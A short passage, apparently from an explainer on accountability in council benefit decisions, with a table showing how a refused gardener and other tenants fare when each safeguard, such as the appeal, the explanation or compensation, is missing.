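Taking away any one of these mechanisms changes the outcome:

| What is missing | What happens |
|---|---|
| The published assessment | The gardener gets her money, but the head of benefits can say that the firm set the threshold |
| The record of the officer's work | The council can claim that the officer studied the accounts, and nobody can show otherwise |
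| The explanation | The gardener doesn't know what went wrong, so she may assume that the refusal was right and not appeal |
| The appeal | She knows exactly why the council refused her and still can't pay her rent |
| Compensation | She gets her benefit but has to cover the late-rent charge herself |
| Learning from appeals | She gets her money, while most of the other 59 tenants probably don't |

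Losing the appeal would be the worst of these failures for the gardener, because nothing else gets her the money. The failure in the last row is worse for the council's tenants as a whole. It is also the easiest to miss, because the one person who complained is now satisfied.
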